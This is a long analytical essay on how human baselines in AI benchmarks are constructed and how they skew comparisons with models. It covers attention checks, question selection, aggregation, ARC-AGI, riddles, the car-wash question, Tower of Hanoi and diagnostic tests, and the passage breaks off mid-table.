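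Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, studied whether models follow a company rule when there is a good reason to break it. They had seven crowdworkers judge each of 1,200 scenarios. To check that workers were paying attention, they included dummy scenarios that told workers which option to choose, and discarded all the answers of anyone who chose a different one. They accepted only people aged 23 or over with work experience, since the questions were about business.

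It is safer to exclude people for failing a dummy question than for doing badly on the test. The ARC Prize Foundation dropped sessions in which players hurried through the games, reasoning that these players had probably misunderstood how the pay worked. That is a reasonable guess, but people who found the games baffling might also have hurried, and dropping them raises the baseline.

Attention checks won't catch a crowdworker who pastes the questions into a chatbot. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated, from a small study, that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a text-summarising task. This makes people look better than they are on questions that models answer well, and worse on questions that researchers chose because models get them wrong. The researchers are then partly comparing one model with another. Testing people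 in person, as the ARC Prize Foundation did, avoids most of this but costs far more.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

Test designers can also change how a model compares with people by choosing which questions to keep. Suppose a model and a group of people both get 80% of 1,000 candidate questions right, and their mistakes are independent. If the designer keeps only the 200 questions that the model got wrong, the model's score on the finished test is 0% and the people's is still 80%.

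*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 questions containing requests that can't work, hidden among numbers and other details that suggest a calculation is needed. The title refers to someone who wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too.

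Experts wrote the first scenarios, and language models produced variations on them. A strong model then tried to answer each variation. If the trap worked and the question sounded natural, the question could go into the benchmark. If the trap failed, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. For each scenario, the researchers kept the five best versions, using a formula that gave higher scores to versions that caused worse failures.

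The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions, and eight of the models avoided it in less than 30%. The marking was also strict, since a model failed if it noticed the problem only after working through the numbers, or if it pointed out the problem but went along with the request anyway.

Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They also tested no people. The scores are therefore evidence that models can miss things that seem obvious once pointed out, but not that people miss fewer of them. The puzzles about cards and bank tellers should make us wary of assuming that any adult would score close to 100%.

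The effect of this kind of selection is less extreme in practice than in the invented example. Models don't all fail on the same questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 in particular tended to fail on different questions from the rest. Romero and colleagues also cite evidence that people and AI systems tend to find the same questions difficult, so a test made harder for models may become somewhat harder for people too. But because the questions were selected for being hard for models, the selection should be expected to lower models' scores more than people's.

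The ARC Prize Foundation instead selects games that people can solve. It tested 414 candidate games on about ten people each and considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them solved it completely. This raises the human score because it removes the games that almost nobody solved completely. It is a sensible way to make a test that people can pass, but the result is not a fair sample of the puzzles people might face.

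### Turning many answers into one number

Once everyone has taken the test, the researchers still have to summarise the results. Suppose each person has a 65% chance of getting any question right, and people's mistakes are independent of one another. The average person scores 65%. But the researchers could instead let eleven people vote on each question and count it as correct if at least six are right:

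P(at least 6 of 11) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.85

Or they could count a question as correct if at least one of three people gets it right:

P(at least 1 of 3) = 1 − 0.35³ ≈ 0.96

The human baseline is now 65%, 85% or 96%, and a model that scores 80% is either well above it or well below it.

These calculations depend on people's mistakes being independent, which they seldom are. If everyone got the same 65% of the questions right, all three baselines would be 65%. Voting helps only when most people are right. About 19% of people solve the letters-and-numbers version of Wason's card problem, so a majority of eleven people would get it right less than 1% of the time, while at least one of three people would solve it 47% of the time.

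The average estimates how well one person will do, and the vote estimates how well a committee will do. The share of questions that at least one person solved shows how much of the test is humanly possible. Reporting that share as if it were the average is misleading.

BIG-bench reported the scores of the average rater and the best rater. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues later picked out 23 of its tasks on which no model had beaten the average rater. On these, the average rater scored about 68%, and the best rater on each task about 94%. OpenAI's Codex, a long-obsolete model, scored about 74% when they had it write out its reasoning, which was above the average rater but still about 20 points below the best. The 94% may not be any one person's score, because different raters could be the best at different tasks.

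### The ARC-AGI tests

The gap between the average person's score and the share of puzzles that at least some people solve is larger still on the ARC-AGI tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports an independent study in which 1,729 crowdworkers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. The foundation has emphasised that 99% of these puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to each.

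That 99% is not surprising. If ten people each had a 64% chance of solving a puzzle, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would solve it more than 99.99% of the time. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that people averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, though at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

ARC Prize claims that people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each of the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. ARC Prize uses private games for official scores and describes them as considerably harder, so the average success rate on those is probably lower.

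| Test | Average participant | Solved by at least some people |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 64% | 99% (one of ten) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | 100% (two people, within two attempts) |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% of attempts | 100% (two people) |

Requiring two solvers out of about ten is a lenient standard. If only a fifth of people could solve a game, at least two of ten players would still solve it 62% of the time. "Humans can solve 100%" is true in the sense that each game was solvable by at least some untrained people, but the typical person failed at more than half the public games they tried.

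Models don't get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 just for solving the games. Each game has several levels, and a model's score on a level depends on how many actions it used compared with people:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation limits the bonus for beating the baseline, gives later levels more weight and averages the results across all games.

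A model's score also depends on which statistic summarises the human results. When the test came out in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. The foundation soon switched to the median player, partly because a lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that careful play couldn't match. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 60 and 90 actions. A model that takes 50 actions would have scored (25 / 50)² = 25% under the old rule, but scores (40 / 50)² = 64% under the new one.

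Even the new baseline is stricter than it sounds, because it is the median of only the people who finished the level. If ten people try the level described above and five finish, the median finisher, who took 40 actions, did better than seven of the ten. A model can therefore score below 100% and still do better than most of the people who tried.

Models have caught up quickly on ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December, also with software that preserved its reasoning.

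The 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores concerns how closely the model's test conditions match those of the human participants. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

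The higher scores seem the fairer comparison, because people can remember what they were thinking a minute ago and neither setting contains hints about the games. The conditions still aren't identical, because the people had at most half an hour per game, while a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, since only moves count as actions.

### The best of a few experts

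TasteVal sets a much higher human standard. To measure how well models choose experiments in AI research, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, many from leading companies and universities, to work on eight problems. The expert baseline for each problem is the best attempt among the two or more experts who tried it.

To get good work from the experts, the researchers paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts and the models had the same budgets and the same AI assistant to write the code, so nobody lost points for programming slowly. None of the experts ran out of time, but they took a while to get used to the format. An automatic monitor sent back an average of 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for the best model. The experts' proposals were much less likely to be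 sent back towards the end, and rejected proposals didn't use up their computing budget.

Taking the best attempt raises the human baseline. With 24 experts and eight problems, there were three experts per problem on average. If experts' scores on a problem followed a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of three would score about 58.5 on average. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model's results over six attempts per problem, so the models' scores had no similar increase.

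The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat this baseline. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's lead over a typical expert would presumably have been larger. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

Jaffe and Sherburn's interval allows for chance in the choice of problems and in the model's attempts, but treats the human results as fixed. It therefore leaves out the possibility that three other experts would have set a higher or lower standard, which could matter a good deal because the experts' results varied widely.

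### Nine people

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice common-sense questions, many of them trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* gives the human baseline as 84%, based on nine people who answered some of the questions.

How far could a baseline from nine people be from the true average? That depends on how much people differ, so suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one group of nine to another, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

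10 / √9 ≈ 3.3 points

For such a small group, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, or 7.7 points, so the true average could plausibly be from 76% to 92%. A model that scores 80% might be above or below the average person. With 100 people and the same spread, the interval would run from 82% to 86%, and the same model would clearly be below average.

The calculation also assumes that the nine were a random sample of the people the baseline is meant to represent. If they were all friends of the designers, for example, testing 900 more of the designers' friends would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the general public's score. The nine also answered only some of the questions, so the baseline could be too high or too low if those were easier or harder than the rest.

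The interval describes the average human score, not the spread of individual scores, so a model that scores 75% could be below the human average and still do better than a fair number of people.

SimpleBench's standard prompt tells models that they always pick the most realistic answer, which is a useful hint on a trick question. People would need the same hint for the conditions to match.

### Reporting standards and a scale for everyone

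Readers can allow for most of these choices if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for companies that publish the results of testing AI models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Under it, a company that uses a human baseline should report who the participants were, how it recruited them, how it got them to perform well, how their test differed from the model's, and what their results were. A company without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

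This would have revealed the mismatch in the virology test. But STREAM is a reporting standard and doesn't cover the quality of the tests. A company could follow it perfectly with a baseline from nine people, as long as it reported that number.

Romero and colleagues more ambitiously aim to place questions, and then AI systems, on a scale that represents the whole population of the world. They started with questions that large numbers of people had already answered, including some from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They gave a language model each question, along with a description of the people who had answered it and the share who got it right, and asked it to estimate how many people in the world would answer correctly. The model was supposed to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

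They turn the estimated share, p, into a level of difficulty:

level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. A question that 65% could answer is at about level 0.2. Each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge has its own base, adjusted so that the levels mean the same thing across all of them. On these scales, current AI systems score higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other abilities.

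In a check of the method, the language model predicted the results of a whole sample from those of one group within it, and the best versions came close. That is encouraging, but the check covers only people who took the tests. Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's adults, and the estimates are likely to be least reliable for people with little schooling, who are largely missing from both the test data and the text that language models learn from. For now, the scale can help people notice how unusual most comparison groups are, but it can't replace testing a wider range of people.

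## What happens when people take the tests that models fail

A few research teams have given people and models the same questions instead of guessing what people would do. The models' disadvantage shrank or disappeared on some of these tests and remained on others. In one experiment, people mostly succeeded where the models failed, and vice versa. A fair comparison also requires the same instructions, practice and scoring, which people and models seldom get.

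### Who kissed whom

For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 questions about who did what to whom and put them to 400 people recruited online and seven models from 2023 and early 2024. One question was whether anyone had kissed Molly, given the sentence "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly". The official answer is no.

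People got about 90% right. Only three of the seven models did better than guessing, and the best, GPT-4, got 83%. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models didn't really understand language. They expected the reply that only the best model should count, so they compared GPT-4 with the best people, 51 of whom made no mistakes. But by that standard the other 349 people, or 87%, failed too.

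In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had scored so well because they could look back at the sentence after reading the question. They gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the sentence and the question together, as in the original study. The other half read the sentence first and couldn't return to it once the question appeared. The models' scores in this comparison are for one-word answers.

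| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| o1 | 100% |
| People in the original study, sentence in view | About 90% |
| People in the new study, sentence in view | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| People in the new study, sentence out of view | 73.0% |

Without rereading, people did worse than both GPT-4 and Falcon, two of the original seven models. OpenAI's o1, a newer model, got everything right. (The preprint also calls it o1-mini, so it isn't clear which version took the test.)

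Taking the sentence away seems unfair to people, because a language model can draw on every word of its prompt while it answers. Goldberg and colleagues reply that people mostly reread when they have failed to understand, so a score with rereading exaggerates how well they understood the first time. That may be true, but the model has no first reading to compare with theirs. If the aim is to test whether people can work out who kissed whom, limited memory is an incidental obstacle, like having to do a sum without paper. In that case the 85.2% they scored with rereading is the better human baseline, and it puts them about four points ahead of GPT-4 and about nine ahead of Falcon. The 73.0% they scored without rereading is a better guide to how well people follow such a sentence when they hear it once in conversation.

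Changing the procedure narrowed the gap between people and the original models, and a better model, o1, closed it with a perfect score. This test can therefore no longer support the claim that language models understand sentences less well than people.

Some of the official answers are also open to dispute. Two-fifths of the questions involve kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. Somebody who hears that Molly kissed Donna might reasonably suppose that Donna kissed her back, especially when the question begins "In this context". Dentella and colleagues acknowledged that some people would read it this way. People made more errors on these questions in both studies, and so did the weakest models, Bard and Gemini. Some of the answers that the researchers counted as misunderstandings were probably sensible guesses about how people behave.

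Goldberg and colleagues found other reasons to think the original study had underrated the models. Two of their coders reviewed the models' longer answers and judged that the original team had marked 25% of them too harshly or wrongly. They also compared the probabilities that one model, Llama 2, assigned to the correct and incorrect answers, and the correct answer was more probable for every question. Only 66% of Llama 2's written answers were right, which suggests that it had an ability those answers didn't show. As with Hu and Frank's grammar test, though, there is no human score to compare with the probability result.

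### Grammar that most people reject

Dentella and colleagues had opened their paper with a list of odd sentences whose grammar GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly misjudged. They took the correct answers from linguistic analysis and gave no human results. Goldberg and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven of the sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical).

"Dogs dogs dog dogs" is grammatical because "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow". It means that dogs followed by other dogs themselves follow dogs. Participants rated it 2.08 on average. They rated "More people have been to Russia than I have" 4.85, though that sentence only sounds fine and has no clear meaning.

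Goldberg and colleagues report that people's ratings diverged from the official answers on six of the seven sentences. That count is arguably one too high, because people rated one of the six, an ungrammatical sentence, at 3.76, which is below the scale's midpoint of 4 and so on the same side as the official answer. Even if the count is five, people disagreed with most of the answers that were supposed to show how models fall short of people. The participants agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on most of the sentences.

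Dentella and colleagues can reply with their argument that people can process such sentences correctly if they stop to think. Many people probably would accept the dogs sentence once someone had explained it. But this is a point about people's competence, and the case against the models was based on the models' performance.

Goldberg and colleagues also gave GPT-4o new sentences with the same structures. When asked to rate them as professional linguists would, it matched the official answers on five of seven. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), reports that some reasoning models come close to the idealised judgements when asked to respond as an expert in syntax. A model's answers can therefore match either the linguists' norm or the judgements of ordinary speakers, depending on what the user requests, so a researcher has to decide which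 standard applies before marking an answer wrong.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The traditional explanation is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the cowboy leaves three days after he arrived. They altered 30 riddles this way, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original while removing the need for a clever answer.

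Nine models answered every riddle and every altered riddle ten times. A hundred people from Princeton University's participant pool each answered six questions, three of each kind. The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%.

Across both kinds of question, the models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%, but these similar averages don't show whether they found the same riddles hard. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles. People's mistakes on the real riddles were more mixed. Taking the question too literally caused 57.6% of them, and most of the rest presumably came from looking for a trick and finding the wrong one.

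People's scores depend on how the researchers marked the answers. They had planned to accept one answer to each riddle, but found that other answers also made sense. For example, if a cowboy arrives and leaves on the same day of the week after one night, he could have arrived just after midnight and left in the morning. Accepting such answers raised people's score on the real riddles by almost 14 points. It made much less difference on the altered riddles, where people scored higher than on the real ones under either marking rule.

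| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People, only the planned answer accepted | 36.7% | 77.4% |
| People, other sensible answers accepted | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models, other sensible answers accepted | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. People did better than the average model on these riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the human average on both kinds of question.

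Memory explains part of the models' pattern. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But Gemini was seldom misled by the riddles it remembered, so memorising a riddle doesn't prevent a model from noticing a change to it.

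The conditions favoured people in one respect. They had as long as they liked, while none of the models used extended reasoning and the instructions asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. This handicapped the models much as hiding the sentence handicapped Goldberg and colleagues' participants. It could matter a good deal, because even a brief check of the calendar would show that the cowboy's departure needs no explaining. The experiment therefore shows how 2026 models answer riddles quickly, but perhaps not how well they can answer them with more reasoning.

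The comparison on the real riddles also disadvantaged people because the researchers discarded eight human answers where the participant already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised. The models' 84.9% is a fair measure of how often they give the right answer, but it is too high as a measure of how well they solve unfamiliar riddles.

### Riddles that models don't know by heart

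On average, people did much better than AI models on Japanese children's riddles. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 38 models released between 2023 and 2025, using riddles that depend on puns, on numbers read aloud as words or on taking written characters apart. On 120 of these riddles, people averaged 52.9%, models without extended reasoning 7.6%, and models with it 17.6%. GPT-5, the newest model, did much better than the other reasoning models, and its score was within the 95% interval for the human average (46.6% to 59.2%).

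In this case the average describes few people. Each of the 126 participants answered 20 riddles, and the most common scores were 0 and 20. A model that scored 53% would do better than a large group who solve almost none of these riddles and worse than another large group who solve almost all of them.

The models also sometimes gave a wrong answer even though the correct one had appeared in their written reasoning. Mizumoto and colleagues searched the reasoning of four models and found that these cases made up between 5% and 39% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. The higher figure may exaggerate the problem, because a simple text search doesn't show whether a model had seriously considered the correct answer or only listed it in passing.

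An older study, *Decoding Stumpers* (Goldstein, Havin and colleagues, 2023), also found models weak at checking answers. It used short riddles in which a misleading first impression blocks the solution. In one, Alex is related by blood to Bobbie, and Bobbie to Charlie, but Alex isn't related to Charlie. (Alex and Charlie could be Bobbie's parents.) People solved 38% of these riddles, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 58%. When asked to pick the right solution from two, people who had solved the riddle were always correct and those who hadn't were correct 64% of the time, while most of the models did worse than chance.

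A collection of the riddles with their answers had appeared in 2021, so the models may have seen some of them. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 reword the riddles, the two models' average fell to 43%. The new versions may just have been harder, but the researchers didn't test people on them. In 2023, GPT-4 would have ranked ahead of people on a test of solving the riddles but behind them on a test of checking solutions. Both models are now obsolete, and a current one could probably choose between two solutions easily, but the results are still a useful warning that a comparison with people can depend on which skill is tested.

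### The car-wash question

The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away began as a post on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. The person who posted it had asked four chatbots, and all of them recommended walking. The post spread widely, and many people pointed out that humans might make the same mistake.

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) compares models and people on the same question. Asked once, 11 of the 53 models gave the correct answer, "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 106 of the 530 answers (20%) were correct. Rapidata, a data company, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive".

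This is a large gap, though the test wasn't designed to measure how well people can reason. Wunderlich was writing for Opper, a company that sells access to models and tools for giving them more context, and his article recommends more context as a remedy for such failures. He doesn't mention any reward for a correct answer. By his account, people had two buttons and no time to think. The models, however, had to give a reason for their choice.

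With two buttons, people can also be right by accident. If everyone who saw the catch chose "drive" and everyone else pressed a button at random, the share who saw it, s, would be given by:

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.715, so s = 0.43

If everyone who missed the catch chose "walk", the share who saw it would be the full 71.5%. The true share could be anywhere between these figures, or even lower if some people chose "drive" for another reason. Nobody asked the 10,000 people for their reasons. Perplexity's Sonar models, for example, answered "drive" on the first run because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution.

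Wunderlich also compares GPT-5, which was right in seven out of ten runs, with the average human at 71.5%. These percentages measure different things, because GPT-5 changed its answer between runs, whereas the human figure comes from thousands of people who each answered once, most of whom would presumably give the same answer again. His claim that people beat 48 of the 53 models is also mistaken. Seven models scored above 71.5%, so people beat 46.

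### What the models know about car washes

Most models that recommend walking have learned that a car has to be at the car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, and the answer was "walk" in all 20 trials. When she followed up by asking how the car would get washed, which was a strong hint, the model corrected its answer in 19 of the 20.

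Jo then changed the instructions. Telling the model where the car was parked, along with other facts about the user, raised its score to 30%. Making the model describe the situation and the task before recommending an action raised the score to 85%, although this added no new facts. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in the successful trials, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

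The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when it had only these instructions. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly between 0% and 30% of the time.

Wu and colleagues found something similar with their larger set of impossible requests. Models could often supply the missing piece of common sense when the question no longer prompted them to calculate. On 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway.

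These results suggest a failure of performance more than a lack of knowledge. That distinction matters to someone studying what models understand, but less to a person who wants advice, because the quality of the advice depends on the model's performance. It would also be unfair to compare Jo's 85% with the 71.5% for people, who weren't told to think about the task first. They would probably have done better with that instruction.

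### Testing the question both ways

A model may answer "drive" because it tends to recommend driving, without taking the car into account. To test for this, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares questions where a hidden condition matters with nearly identical questions where it doesn't. For example, someone who wants a gift card from the car wash can walk there. A model that takes the condition into account should answer the two versions differently.

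They wrote 100 such pairs and measured what they call selectivity:

selectivity = share choosing the demanding option when it is necessary − share choosing it when it isn't

A model that always says "drive" would be right whenever the car is dirty, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0. The human raters chose the demanding option 96.5% of the time when it was necessary and 9.8% of the time when it wasn't, for a selectivity of 0.867. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the demanding option when it was necessary, but also chose it 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a selectivity of 0.816. GPT-5.4 scored 0.610. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.876, scored higher than the raters.

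The human figure is too high to use as a baseline for the public. The raters were 22 trained volunteers paid $35 an hour, and the researchers kept a question only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the answer. That rule alone nearly guarantees a human score of 80% or more. It removed ambiguous questions, but it also removed ones that people find difficult, as the selection of the ARC-AGI-3 games did. If these raters had been typical of the 10,000 people who answered the car-wash question, the rule might have removed that question.

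The team tested recent models in July 2026 and found that the original weakness was still there. When something had to be physically present, as with the car, the ten models were right 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for the other kinds of hidden condition. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time on these physical-presence questions. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. Two of the ten models made almost no mistakes on physical-presence questions, so not all language models have this weakness. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may well have overcome it.

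### Human-like fallacies

Models also make some of the mistakes that psychologists have studied in people. Participants in the 1983 experiment on belief and logic accepted far more invalid arguments when they agreed with the conclusion. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models are also affected by an argument's content, not only its validity. When a model accepts a bad argument for a believable conclusion, it breaks the norm in a way that people also do, so the mistake is poor evidence that it reasons unlike us.

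In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether such mistakes disappear as models improve. They used a theory of reasoning by Philipp Koralus, a member of the team. According to this theory, people treat what they hear as a question with several possible answers and use new information to discard some of them, often too soon.

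For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? In unpublished data that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60% of people said that she does. That doesn't follow, because John could have a queen and somebody else a jack while Sally has a king as well, even though her king seems to point to the first possibility.

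A computer program based on the theory generated 383 problems that should lead people into a fallacy like this. The researchers rewrote them as stories about subjects such as alchemy, so that neither beliefs nor memorised answers would help, and gave them to 38 models. For each model they calculated:

fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

The fallacy rate tended to be higher for stronger models, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stronger models were no more likely to be right, and the average model was right only 41% of the time.

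The fallacy rate is the share of a model's errors that the theory predicts, so a model can have a higher rate without being less accurate. If two models each get 200 problems wrong, and the theory predicts 60 of one model's errors and 100 of the other's, their fallacy rates are 30% and 50%. The second model's errors are more human-like, but the two models are equally accurate. Across the 38 models, the researchers found no significant link between a model's strength and the total number of fallacies it committed. The paper's title is therefore correct only if "more" modifies "human-like" rather than "errors".

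The researchers also found that reversing the order of the premises prevented many of the models' fallacies, including 65% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The order makes no logical difference, but it affects people's reasoning too. This is better evidence of a resemblance than the correlation, because the same irrelevant change affects both models and people.

Nobody gave the 383 problems to people. The errors count as human-like because a theory predicts that people would make them, and the theory might be wrong about some of these problems. The low average is also a poor guide to what current models can do, because the models tested date from early 2025 or before and the best of them already got 91.7% right.

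### The Tower of Hanoi

The absence of human test-takers was more striking in a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767.

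The models solved small versions but began to fail at seven or eight discs. With eight, they typically made their first wrong move after about 40 correct ones. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested models on the puzzles again, Apple's team took this as a sign that the models' reasoning breaks down in long plans. The models also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard for them.

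A reply called *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the puzzle mostly tests the ability to write out a long list of moves, each of which is easy to work out. In a preliminary test, several models did very well when asked for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs. Apple's researchers answered the related complaint that the models ran out of room by noting that the failures came at 100 to 200 moves, well within the length the models could handle, and that the first mistakes came even earlier.

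Both sides have a point. A correct program shows that a model can state the general method, although it could have copied the program, which is a standard exercise for students. Failing to carry out the method is a real failure as well. But a sudden collapse at eight discs doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning. Suppose that somebody knows the method perfectly and makes a slip in one move out of 40, at random. Their chance of writing out a whole solution without a mistake is:

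- Five discs: 0.975³¹ ≈ 46%
- Seven discs: 0.975¹²⁷ ≈ 4%
- Eight discs: 0.975²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.2%

This person would also appear to collapse at seven or eight discs, and their first mistake would come after about 40 moves on average. The calculation doesn't show that the models failed for this reason. A constant error rate wouldn't explain, for instance, why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. People also give up on hard puzzles, though, as many ARC-AGI-3 players did.

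There seems to be no published human baseline for the puzzles under the conditions that the models faced, so we don't know how many people could write out 255 moves correctly. Matching those conditions would be awkward. Someone playing with real discs can see where they are after every move, so they can't easily lose track. The baseline test in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) required models to produce the whole solution in one go, with no board to look at. A person would have to do the same, perhaps with scrap paper to stand in for the model's written reasoning. Most adults would probably need someone to teach them the method first, and some would surely lose their place.

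The Apple results are also a year and a half old. GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require long series of moves, almost perfectly once it could keep its earlier reasoning. It saw the result of each move, which isn't the same as writing out a solution without feedback, but its performance makes the failures of 2025 weak evidence about how well current models can plan.

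## How the verdict changes between typical people and experts

Comparing AI with only one group of people can mislead, because the same system may do better than one group and worse than another. In a few fields, researchers have compared AI with more than one group, or with similar people under different conditions. Whether AI is "better than doctors", for example, depends a good deal on which doctors took part and whether they could look things up.

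### Diagnosing difficult cases

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. Between them, the doctors keep a ranked list of possible diseases, choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, object to needless expense and check the panel's work. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system being tested then asks questions and orders tests, and another language model with the full case file reveals only the information requested. Each doctor or system gets one attempt at a diagnosis, which counts as correct if it is close enough to the official one that treatment would be much the same.

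The comparison group was 21 doctors from the US and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best of them got 41%. MAI-DxO got up to 85.5% across all 304 cases, and GPT-4o, an older model working without the panel, got 49.3%.

The doctors couldn't use search engines, medical websites or language models, because the cases are published online and the researchers didn't want anyone to find the answers. They worked alone and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, although there was no time limit. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors can normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

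In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* that included doctors with reference materials. A Korean news article, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the scores for both conditions and for a separate set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases and conditions | Doctors | MAI-DxO | MAI-DxO's score divided by the doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases, doctors without references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
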